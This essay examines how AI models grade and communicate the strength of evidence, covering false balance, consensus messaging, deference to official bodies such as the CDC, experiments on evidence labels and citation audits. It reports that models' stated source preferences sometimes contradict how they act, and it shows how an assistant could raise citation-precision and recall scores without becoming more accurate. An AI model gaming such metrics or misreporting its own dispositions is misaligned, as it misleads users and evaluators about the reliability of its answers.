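The share of health questions with no good study behind them is hard to estimate, partly because companies that sell answers have done some of the counting. In *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025) used 2,972 questions that doctors and researchers had sent to Atropos Health, a company that produces studies from patients' medical records and employs all five authors. They ran the questions through System, an AI tool that searches published medical papers, and through the company's own library of studies. They also ran 1,739 of the questions through Perplexity, restricted to academic sources.

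An AI judge gave an answer a green badge if the retrieved text directly addressed the question and the answer kept to that text. System received green badges for 44.6% of its questions, Perplexity for 21.3% and the company's library for 50.1%. Baldwin and colleagues, whose employer produces new studies, concluded that published sources leave about 55% of biomedical questions inadequately answered and that more studies of that kind are part of the remedy.

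The 55% is a poor estimate of how much research is missing. System and Perplexity draw on the same literature, yet one did twice as well as the other, so many of the failures must have come from the search. Both tools fell short of green on only 45.3% of the questions they both received. People may also send a question to such a service because they couldn't find an answer elsewhere. The library also has an advantage because its studies were made in response to earlier inquiries, and some may have been made for the test questions.

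The badge doesn't measure certainty of evidence either. Baldwin and colleagues describe green answers as areas of well-established evidence, but their judge checked only whether answers were relevant and faithful to the text, so a faithful summary of one weak study could be rated green.

In 2022 Jeremy Howick and colleagues found a larger gap with a stricter test. Of 1,567 treatments covered by Cochrane reviews, 5.6% had high-certainty evidence of benefit. Many of the others had moderate-certainty evidence and may still work. These were all treatments that someone thought worth a formal review, so the evidence on everyday questions about diets and supplements is probably weaker still.

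### False balance

An assistant can reasonably present several views when evidence is missing. Giving views similar weight is false balance when the evidence, or expert opinion, heavily favours one. For example, "some researchers link MMR to autism while others disagree" is false balance even if both halves are literally true.

Experiments suggest that presenting both sides of a question affects what readers believe. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) gave people different versions of a news article about vaccines and autism. Those who read a version that presented both sides were less sure that vaccines are safe, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than those who read only that there is no link.

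Derek Koehler (2016) showed participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. The comments made these participants see less difference between statements on which the panel was nearly unanimous and statements that divided it, even though they had also seen the counts. An assistant that mentions a 95% majority and then gives each side a paragraph may have a similar effect on readers.

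An assistant makes the opposite mistake when it presents a disputed matter as settled, for example by giving only the British position on e-cigarettes or only the WHO's.

### Telling people that scientists agree

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on whether telling people about a scientific consensus changes their minds about climate change, genetically engineered food and vaccination. Reading one message about scientific agreement raised people's estimates of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the facts themselves by 0.12. The average person who saw a message would rank at about the 71st percentile of the comparison group on perceived agreement, but only at about the 55th on belief. Few of the experiments concerned vaccines, so the combined result is weak evidence about vaccination specifically.

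A larger test in 2024 found much the same. Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, in a study with 10,527 participants in 27 countries. The message raised people's estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but raised belief in climate change and worry about it by 0.1 or less. It had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of the scientists regard climate change as a crisis made no further difference.

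Small changes in belief can still affect what people do. In the Czech Republic in 2021, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that about 90% trusted the Covid vaccines. Members of the public typically guessed about 50%. The researchers told the true figure to a random part of a sample of 2,101 people, and vaccination over the next nine months was roughly four or five percentage points higher in this group. A sentence about consensus probably has much less effect on readers who, unlike the people in this study, already know that experts agree.

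In all these studies the messages were true. A false claim of consensus might well be just as persuasive, so an assistant needs to check that experts agree before saying so.

### Claims that no trial can settle

The same categories apply to historical claims, although historians can't run trials. Their evidence consists of documents, objects and measurements, and they ask how close each source is to the event, whether the sources are independent and who had a motive to mislead.

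The claim that Norse sailors reached North America before Columbus was speculative for centuries, because the main evidence was a pair of Icelandic sagas written down about 200 years after the voyages they describe. In 1960 Helge Ingstad and Anne Stine Ingstad found the remains of Norse buildings at L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland. In 2021 Margot Kuitems and colleagues dated wood from the site that had been cut with metal blades. A solar storm in about 993 had left a spike of radioactive carbon in trees around the world, and by counting the rings between that spike and the bark, the team found that three different trees had been cut in 1021. The claim is now about as secure as one supported by large trials, because the texts, buildings and tree rings could each be wrong but are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

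Related claims have much weaker support. Excavators at the site also found butternuts, which don't grow in Newfoundland, so the Norse probably travelled further south, but nobody has found where they landed. The Kensington Runestone, which a Minnesota farmer reported finding in 1898, supposedly records a Norse expedition in 1362. The great majority of rune specialists think the inscription is modern.

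The main problem with breaking news is that reports that seem independent often share a source. Two days after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, CNN, the Associated Press and other outlets reported an arrest, which the FBI soon denied. The outlets relied on unnamed officials and may have been repeating the same tip, even though their reports seemed to confirm one another. Separate eyewitnesses and footage matched to the place and time support a news report in the way that repeated studies support a medical claim.

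A lack of other reports can also be evidence that an event didn't happen, and the evidence is stronger the more likely people would have been to notice the event. If nobody else has reported an explosion in central London after an hour, it probably didn't happen, but the same lack of reports from a remote village means very little. These judgements can change within minutes, so an assistant should give the time along with the status, as in "unconfirmed at 3 pm".

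### Should an assistant defer to official bodies?

An assistant could avoid most of this weighing by repeating what official bodies publish, and consumer advice often favours such sources. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports the US drug regulator, tells people that information from vetted sources such as the regulator and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is more likely to be accurate. Consumer Reports suggests telling a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals.

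The full argument for deference goes roughly like this:

1. Few readers can check health claims against the original studies, so they have to rely on someone.
2. Official bodies employ specialists who review the evidence systematically.
3. What these bodies publish follows from the specialists' reviews.
4. Their statements are therefore more likely to be right than anything else an assistant might repeat.
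5. An assistant should therefore give the official position as its answer.

America.gov, an AI assistant the White House launched on 29 September 2026, promises "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that America.gov's developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. On launch day, Kennedy told a summit that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

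An assistant limited to official sources can be no more reliable than those sources, and the CDC's page on vaccines and autism is a poor one. The CDC used to state there that studies had shown no link, according to Good Morning America, but it replaced that statement on 19 November 2025 (*Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, 2025). In April 2026, the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page described the old statement as lacking a basis in evidence, on the grounds that researchers had not ruled out a link between autism and the vaccines given to infants. The CDC changed the page again in July 2026 but kept that verdict (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*).

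The page is partly accurate. Official reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The old statement covered every vaccine, although there was much less direct research on this one than on MMR. But "not ruled out" would be true of any vaccine, because no study can exclude every effect, however small. According to CBS News, Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation told reporters that researchers can't run a study to show that one thing does not cause another, but that a "mountain of studies" has cleared vaccines.

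The CDC acknowledges that major reviews found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, with high strength of evidence. It then discounts those reviews because the studies are observational. By that standard, the link between smoking and lung cancer would also be unproven. The CDC's page also highlights a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of vaccine aluminium, found in one subgroup of a large Danish study that found no increase in neurodevelopmental disorders overall. Researchers who make 50 comparisons where there is no real effect can expect two or three "significant" results by chance.

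A chatbot that summarised this page accurately and linked to it would have full citation support but would still mislead a parent about MMR.

The argument for deference fails here at the third step, from the specialists' reviews to the published statement. Kennedy personally ordered the change, and the CDC's developmental disability group had no say in it, according to POZ. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" is still on the page, with an asterisk. KFF Health News explains that the CDC kept it because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote Kennedy had needed for confirmation. So both the heading and the text contradicting it are there for political reasons. A health department spokesman told Axios that the update reflects "gold standard, evidence-based science". But Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, report that after more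 than a year Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link.

Deferring to official bodies also works only when they agree. The WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the research again in December 2025 and found no causal link. An assistant instructed to follow official sources would have to choose between the WHO and the CDC without guidance from its instructions.

The CDC can still be a good source on other subjects. Maureen Durkin, a professor of population health, told The Transmitter that she considers most of the agency's other information on autism accurate and helpful. Official statements are probably still right far more often than the average web page. But they are least reliable where political leaders care most about the answer, and the number of such subjects can grow. By July 2026, the health department had changed the charters of two advisory committees well beyond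 routine renewal, according to CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters*. Kennedy also announced eight new members of the Preventive Services Task Force in HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026). New members don't necessarily make worse judgements, but a reader can't tell from the panel's name whether its standards have changed.

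Another limit of restricting an assistant to official sources is that whoever runs it can still decide which questions it answers. America.gov's chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It then stopped answering some political questions, though it still debunked other claims by Trump. The change led to speculation that the administration had intervened. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers and others got refusals. The certified results and court rulings on that election had not changed.

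Defenders of deference fairly reply that the alternative gives a few AI companies the power to decide which public agencies to believe. People who dislike a guideline for bad reasons could also demand an exception. An assistant can reduce that risk by applying the same checks to every official statement: whether the body published its review, whether new studies prompted a change, and whether comparable bodies elsewhere agree. It can then attribute the position to that body. If a parent asks about MMR, it could say that large studies have found no increase in autism, that the WHO agrees, and that the CDC has taken a different position on its website since the health secretary had the page rewritten in November 2025.

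## How readers respond to a stated evidence grade

An evidence grade is useful only if readers understand it. Since at least 2005, researchers have tested whether they do, using food labels, health summaries, infographics and climate reports. None of these studies used a chatbot, but participants read short factual claims much like the ones an assistant writes, with and without an evidence label.

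### The infographic on eye protection

In June 2020 The Lancet published an infographic on three ways to avoid catching Covid-19. It gave the chance of infection as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it, and labelled the certainty of that evidence low. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues adapted the graphic in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* (2021) to test whether such a rating affects readers. They chose eye protection rather than masks or distancing because Americans were already arguing about those two.

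In September 2020 the researchers randomly assigned 949 US adults to versions of the information that rated the evidence "high" or "low" and called the rating either "quality of evidence" or "certainty of evidence". In October they tested 1,191 people and added a version with no rating. The infection figures were the same in every version. Participants rated how trustworthy the information was, how effective they thought eye protection was, and how likely they were to wear it in busy public places. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

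| Rating | September, "low" | September, "high" | October, "low" | October, no label | October, "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 4.11 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Effectiveness | 4.16 | 4.64 | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Likelihood of wearing it | 3.47 | 3.85 | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

A "low" label reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by 0.19 compared with no label. These effects are small; the average person who saw "low" would rank at about the 40th percentile of the unlabelled group on trust. The gap between "low" and "high" was larger, at nearly 0.4 standard deviations for trust and about 0.3 for effectiveness. In September, people who saw "low" were also less willing to wear eye protection than people who saw "high" (0.18 standard deviations), but in October the difference was not significant. Calling the rating "quality" or "certainty"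 made no difference to any of the three measures, though people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

Most importantly, the ratings from people who saw no label did not differ significantly from those of people who saw "high". Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled information as if high-quality evidence supported it. The averages suggest a slightly weaker conclusion, since the unlabelled group's ratings of trust and effectiveness were about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". The researchers acknowledge that people may instead assume the evidence is middling and react more strongly to a "low" label than to a "high" one. Under either explanation, leaving out a "low" label makes readers think the evidence is better than it is.

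Clear presentation may also lead readers to overestimate the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, Betsch and colleagues, 2020) describes a focus group on a guide for women with a genetic risk of breast cancer. The participants assumed that anything presented with numbers and graphs must rest on good enough data.

Like the unlabelled infographic, most chat answers are clear and fluent but don't rate the evidence. If readers respond to them in the same way, someone who reads the invented magnesium answer will believe the claim about glycinate, which has no evidence behind it, about as much as the claim about cognitive behavioural therapy. The experiments also suggest that labelling weak claims would change readers' beliefs more than labelling strong ones.

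### When only some claims carry a warning

Labelling only the weak claims can make readers more willing to believe and share the unlabelled ones. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated this with news headlines in 2020. When no headline had a label, participants said they would consider sharing about 30% of the false ones. When the researchers stamped some of the false headlines "FALSE", participants said they would consider sharing 16% of the stamped ones and 36% of the unstamped false ones. In a larger experiment on belief, participants also judged unmarked headlines to be slightly more accurate when others had warnings.

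Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect. Participants apparently took a missing stamp as a sign that someone had checked the headline. The effect disappeared when the researchers also stamped some true headlines "TRUE", because a missing stamp no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

An assistant that adds "the evidence for this is weak" to one sentence in ten might well make the other nine seem better supported than they are. The size of this effect could be quite different from that for false headlines, since a weakly supported health claim is not the same as a false one.

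### Letter grades on food labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food labels, took up evidence grades after losing a lawsuit. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected the agency's refusal to allow health claims with weaker evidence, partly because the FDA had not considered whether a disclaimer could stop such claims from misleading people. Derby and Levy (2005), in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*, tested several disclaimers on 1,920 shoppers at five US malls.

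The claims ranged from well supported (calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis) to very weak (lycopene in spaghetti sauce may reduce the risk of some cancers). Some labels described the evidence in words, as "promising but not conclusive", "limited and inconclusive" or "very limited and preliminary". Others graded it B, C or D on a scale from A to D. Claims at the top level had no disclaimer, as on real packets.

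Shoppers rated the evidence about equally certain whichever disclaimer they read, so the wording failed to convey how strong the evidence was. In a study by the International Food Information Council, only 22% of consumers could put the disclaimers in the right order, according to Packaging World's *FTC criticizes health claims*. About 17% would put three disclaimers in the right order by guessing.

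Shoppers rated the evidence lower as the grade fell from B to D. But those who saw the grade the researchers considered correct for the claim about omega-3 in tuna (B) or selenium in eggs (C) thought the evidence was more certain than did shoppers who saw the same claim with no grade. Only the D on the lycopene claim made the evidence seem less certain, and no correct grade significantly reduced belief in the food's health benefits.

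Derby and Levy suggest that shoppers see health claims as marketing and start out sceptical, so a mild disclaimer makes the manufacturer look honest. This may explain why the result differs from the one for eye protection. People who saw the infographic had little reason to suspect a sales pitch, so they assumed the evidence was good. Shoppers seem to have assumed the evidence was worse than a B for the tuna and worse than a C for the eggs. The effect of a missing label therefore probably depends on how much readers trust the source.

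A later online experiment, FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, also gave the strongest claims an explicit A and began each grade with "FDA says that the science behind this claim is". For dietary supplements, readers could clearly tell all four levels apart with letters, but had difficulty distinguishing A, B and C with wording alone. For foods, both methods worked fairly well, but neither reliably separated A from B. The evidence for supplements seemed 0.6 to 1 point stronger on a five-point scale with an A than with no grade, as one would expect if readers start out sceptical.

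Readers could understand a grade and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. When a food carried a C, they rated the evidence 1.2 points lower than with no grade, but rated the food 0.5 points more likely to prevent the disease. The FDA concluded that none of its schemes was entirely effective.

### Cautious wording

GRADE's standard sentences work only if readers notice the difference between "reduces", "probably reduces" and "may reduce", and there is little sign that they do. When Derby and Levy changed "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" on some labels, shoppers rated the evidence only slightly more certain, and the difference was not statistically significant.

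In the German trial by Büchter and colleagues, 1,633 people imagined they had tinnitus, or ringing in the ears, and read a summary of the research on an invented drug called Oroxil. Some read "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus", and 15% of them considered the benefit proven. Others read "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus", and 11% of them considered it proven. The difference could easily be due to chance.

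Other versions gave one or more reasons for doubt: the studies were small, the participants had all been exposed to loud noise at work, or the company had not published all its studies. None of these reasons affected readers' opinions of the drug much more than a general call for further research did. When a summary gave all three, 47% of readers thought the drug might possibly help, compared with 56% when it gave two. But the results for three reasons and one did not differ significantly, so the drop may have been due to chance. Willingness to take the drug was between 3.2 and 3.3 on a five-point scale in all eight versions.

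The reasons came after the results, which may have weakened their effect. Büchter and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the public doesn't distinguish the quality of evidence from the size of an effect. The format probably mattered too. The eye-protection infographic showed "low" as a separate label, while the German summaries expressed the doubt in a verb or a sentence near the end, where cautious chat answers often put it too.

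A plain statement of how sure the researchers are seems to work better. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel trials with 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway. Participants read a summary of a real randomised trial of whether wearing glasses reduces the risk of catching Covid-19. Some versions described the certainty of the evidence in everyday language such as "not very confident", some used GRADE's wording and symbols, and some did not state it explicitly.

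Participants then said how sure they were about the effect of glasses. The right answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". These are the results for the versions without a margin of error:

| Statement of certainty | Right answer, United States | Right answer, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday language | 37% | 53% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| None | 21% | 42% |

Everyday language also raised the share of Americans who agreed that not enough is known, from 67% to 89%. Most Norwegians agreed even without it. But among those who read the everyday version, nearly half of the Norwegians and more than 60% of the Americans still misjudged how sure they could be.

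More detail did not always help. When Holst and colleagues added a margin of error, about 27% of readers interpreted it correctly. The margin also cancelled much of the benefit of everyday language, because more people thought the evidence was very uncertain.

### Words for probability

Words such as "likely" cause similar trouble, even when an organisation defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of 66% to 100%, while NATO uses it for 60% to 90%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. Readers also have their own definitions. One may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*.

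David Budescu and colleagues have asked people to estimate the probabilities expressed in sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises the results. People's estimates often differed from the official numbers, with high probabilities underestimated and low ones overestimated. Giving people the IPCC's conversion table helped only slightly.

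Experts disagree about what these words mean too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would slide.

Readers understand a probability term better when its numerical range appears right beside it than when the range appears elsewhere. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the US intelligence agencies' official scale on 924 people. Their interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time when they saw only the words and 66% of the time when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A table that opened with a click, or a note that appeared under the cursor, made little difference. An assistant that explains its labels only behind a link might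 therefore help readers little.

Certainty grades have no official percentages to put in brackets, so the closest equivalent is a short explanation beside the grade, such as "low certainty: two small trials".

### Symbols, tables and explanations

Letters have the best evidence for showing readers how the grades rank, at least when every claim has a grade. Symbols may work equally well. Holst and colleagues mention a small earlier trial in which people understood both letters and GRADE's symbols well. Everyday sentences have the best evidence for explaining what a grade means.

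The evidence on tables is mixed. Büchter and colleagues describe a study in which readers of summaries based on GRADE tables ignored the four levels of certainty or merged them into fewer. A revised format seemed to improve understanding in a later trial, but Büchter and colleagues suspect that some readers simply matched phrases in the summary to those in the questions. They suggest that material for the public could describe all evidence of low or very low certainty as "unclear".

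Explaining why a weakness matters can have more effect than naming it. Büchter and colleagues cite a US trial in which fact boxes for prescription drugs included short explanations of two problems, surrogate outcomes and the unknown safety of new drugs. The explanations changed people's choices by 12 and 19 percentage points.

### From printed claims to chat answers

The findings about how people read are the most likely to apply to chat answers. Missing labels and vague verbs should mislead readers on any screen, and readers should still confuse the certainty of evidence with the size of an effect. The strength of these responses in the experiments is much less likely to carry over, because most participants were paid to read one short text and answer questions about it immediately, and several research teams excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks. Someone skimming a long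 answer on a phone may not notice a grade at all. The experiments also measured opinions and intentions, not what people did later.

Most of the texts in these studies made one main claim, while a chat answer may make a dozen. The studies don't show whether readers would compare a dozen grades, ignore them, or average them into an impression of the whole answer. The researchers also chose the grades themselves, whereas an assistant would have to work them out and would sometimes get them wrong.

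The effect of a missing label is especially hard to predict because it seems to depend on how much readers trust the source. Readers who see an assistant as a neutral expert may respond like the people who saw the infographic, while those who suspect it is guessing may respond more like the shoppers. Experiments with AI answers have mostly tested other signals, such as links and model confidence.

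Some differences favour the assistant. People who ask it a question probably care more about the answer than panel members do when reading about an invented drug, and they can ask the assistant what "low" means.

### Informing or persuading

In 2020 eye protection was cheap and possibly useful, but the evidence for it was weak. A truthful "low" label on such a measure will discourage some people from using it, and if the measure works, some of them will fall ill as a result. In the US trial by Holst and colleagues, 36% of people who read no statement about uncertainty said they would probably wear glasses, or recommend them, during a surge in Covid-19. The figure was about 20 percentage points lower among people who read both a statement of certainty and a margin of error.

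Public health officials have a reasonable case for leaving the label out. It often makes sense to act on weak evidence when a measure has little downside. Many readers will take "low quality" to mean "doesn't work", so an accurate label can mislead them. With an infectious disease, someone who skips the measure also puts other people at risk.

But this argument assumes that the measure works, and a low grade means that nobody can be confident it does. The original estimate was that eye protection cut the risk of infection by about two-thirds. The later randomised trial that Holst and colleagues summarised suggested that glasses may slightly reduce the risk but might also slightly increase it. Ordinary glasses are not goggles or face shields, so the trial doesn't refute the earlier estimate, but it does show why the label belonged on the infographic.

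The case for telling readers that evidence is weak starts from the finding that leaving out the grade also affects how they judge the evidence. If people assume that unlabelled evidence is good, a communicator who knows it is weak and doesn't say so is misleading them. Schneider and colleagues consider disclosure vital when a patient is making an individual medical decision. They also point out that hiding the weakness of evidence could discourage the research needed to improve it.

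It is partly sensible for readers to expect a smaller benefit when the evidence is labelled "low". One objection to the label is that it distorts people's judgement, since it made eye protection seem less effective even though the infection figures had not changed. But suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the estimated reduction of 10.5 percentage points is real and a 50% chance that there is no effect. That reader should expect a benefit of about 5 points, and would be wrong to conclude that the benefit is zero.

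Readers trusted a Covid-19 vaccine message that admitted uncertainty about as much as a persuasive one, although officials may also worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive official messages with balanced versions that gave risks as well as benefits, stated uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated UK adults read one of the two versions of the vaccine message. The persuasive version scored 5.28 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the balanced version 5.39, and the two groups' intentions to get vaccinated did not differ.

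In a second study, 1,034 people read about a proposed nuclear power station. They trusted the balanced message slightly more (4.92 against 4.70), but the persuasive one produced more support for the plant. In both studies, people who already had doubts about the subject trusted the balanced message more. Among the strongest supporters of vaccination, about 14% of the sample, the persuasive version did slightly better.

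These results are reassuring about openness in general, but they don't rule out that a "low" label reduces trust. The balanced vaccine message described large clinical trials with good results, so being open about the evidence meant reporting a strength. Each message also changed several things at once, so Kerr and colleagues could not separate the effect of stating evidence quality from the rest. Stating uncertainty about a number seems to do little harm. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 10,519 people in which giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

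An assistant has more reason than a public health campaign to inform people rather than persuade them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to wear goggles on a crowded train is making an individual decision, much like a patient asking a doctor, and has not asked to be persuaded. The assistant can still give advice, for example by explaining that the evidence is weak but that wearing goggles is reasonable because they cost little and are unlikely to do harm. Schneider and colleagues suggested pairing the grade with a justification like this, but did not test whether it would stop the word "low" from putting people off.

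## Who the cited source is and whether it supports the claim

Most assistants don't grade their evidence, and any support they show for a claim is usually a link. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, lists three questions to ask about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader plans to do.

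Models still invent references when they write them from memory, but they seldom do so when they search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated for research by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 1–2% of the web addresses the assistants cited were hallucinated. However, ChatGPT searched the web for only about 6% of its replies and Claude for about 3%, and readers usually have no source to judge when an assistant doesn't search. The share of replies that use search is rising, but assistants search less often for health questions than for travel questions.

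### Stem cell clinics among the links

Some pages that assistants cite belong to businesses that profit if the reader believes them. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study of such links that Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, led. In London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, the researchers asked six chatbots about stem cell treatments for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?"

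The chatbots' answers to the 540 queries contained 5,025 links, or about nine per answer. Of these, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments, about six times the share that led to governments and other public institutions (3.7%). Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media for 11.9%, and community organisations for 9.7%.

For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok.

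A page can be accurate even if its publisher has a commercial interest. The bedtime-story company Slumber Studios reported the magnesium trials fairly, but it can sell its stories whether or not magnesium works. A stem cell clinic, by contrast, depends on patients believing in the treatment. Snyder and colleagues note that clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments exaggerate the benefits, play down the risks and borrow the language of research. Many of the businesses in the study made unsupported claims about treating the three conditions.

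The study counted links, so it doesn't show how often the answers recommended a clinic. An answer could link to a clinic's page while warning readers about the clinic. Stem cells are also an unusually commercial subject, so sellers may account for a much smaller share of links in answers about, say, blood pressure.

### How a page gets cited

In the stem cell study, 17.3% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that doesn't involve stem cells. None of the questions mentioned the therapy. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells to appear in related searches.

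Some businesses now sell advice on getting chatbots to cite a page. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) describes their usual recommendations, which include question-and-answer sections, machine-readable data, and author biographies. Most of the evidence for this advice comes from small case studies, so the advice may not work. But if sites add biographies to attract chatbots, a named author becomes a weaker sign that a page is reliable.

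The assistant's search engine also affects which pages it can cite. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube were among the sites that ChatGPT's and Grok's searches returned most often, but Claude's searches never returned either. Differences between search engines may therefore explain part of the gap between chatbots in the stem cell study.

Amani and colleagues also found that assistants tend to cite the higher-ranked sites among their search results, which the researchers describe as more authoritative. But their ranking, Tranco, measures popularity, so a well-known shopping site can rank far above a specialist medical society.

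### Which sources models believe

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how a source's name affects which of two conflicting sources an AI model follows. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional subjects such as people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't know the answer from their training.

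Each model chose between answers A and B, first without any named sources and then with a fictional source above each table. The researchers measured the change in the probability the model gave to A:

*source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)*

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when it sees the tables without sources. If this rises to 60% when a government agency is named as the source of A and a social media user as the source of B, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

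Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. An academic title made only a small difference.

Repetition reversed these preferences. When the researchers included a social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table. The average shift was about 30 points, although the second copy added no information. When they showed one table under two different users' names, the shift was only about 6 points. The models apparently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed.

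Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. The researchers then gave one small model extra training and a prompt about credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences.

Real web pages often repeat each other. If several clinics publish the same marketing text, an assistant might give it more weight than a single page from a health agency, just as viewers in 2013 could mistake several news reports of an arrest in Boston for independent confirmation. Schuster, Gautam and Markert did not test this, and the models they tested had to pick an answer without reasoning first. Today's leading assistants may be better at recognising copies.

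The models also tended to pick one side of a conflict. In another version of the test, they could choose "Can't be answered", which was the right choice when no sources were named, but seven of the 13 gave it a probability below 3%.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to find out. The researchers asked models to choose the more credible of two sources, then compared the answers with how the models had handled conflicting tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the model had shown with the tables.

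### Citation recall and citation precision

Even an excellent source is useless as a citation if it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Researchers commonly measure this support with *citation recall*, the share of statements that their links fully support, and *citation precision*, the share of links that support the statement they are attached to.

*citation recall = statements that their links fully support ÷ all statements that need support*

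*citation precision = links that support their statement ÷ all links*

Here is an invented answer about magnesium, with the pages that each sentence links to:

| Sentence | Linked page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium may help older adults with insomnia fall asleep sooner. | Mah and Pitre's review | Yes |
| | Slumber Studios' article | Yes |
| Glycinate works better for sleep than citrate. | German trial of bisglycinate | No, it compared glycinate only with a placebo |
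| Magnesium is unlikely to help older adults with muscle cramps. | Cochrane's review of cramps | Yes |
| The US upper limit for magnesium from supplements and medicines is 350 mg a day. | None | – |

Links fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the four links support their sentence, so precision is 75%. The last sentence is true, but it lowers recall because the answer gives readers no way to check it.

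In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang measured citation recall and precision in four early AI search engines. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%, almost the same as in the invented answer.

An assistant can improve these scores without becoming more useful. If it cited five more pages that support the first sentence, precision would rise to 8 ÷ 9, or 89%, but the claim about glycinate would still be wrong. If it deleted the warning about the upper limit, recall would rise from 50% to 67%, although the answer would be less safe to follow.

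The scores also depend on how strictly the judge reads. If the first sentence said that magnesium "helps" older adults fall asleep sooner, a lenient judge might accept Mah and Pitre's review as support because it reports a 17-minute improvement. A strict judge would object that Mah and Pitre rated the certainty of that result low.

### What audits of citations have found

SourceCheckup, an influential early test of medical citations, automatically checks whether the sources a model cites support its statements. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues published it in Nature Communications in 2025. According to the summary of its results in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50–90% of responses, depending on the model, lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

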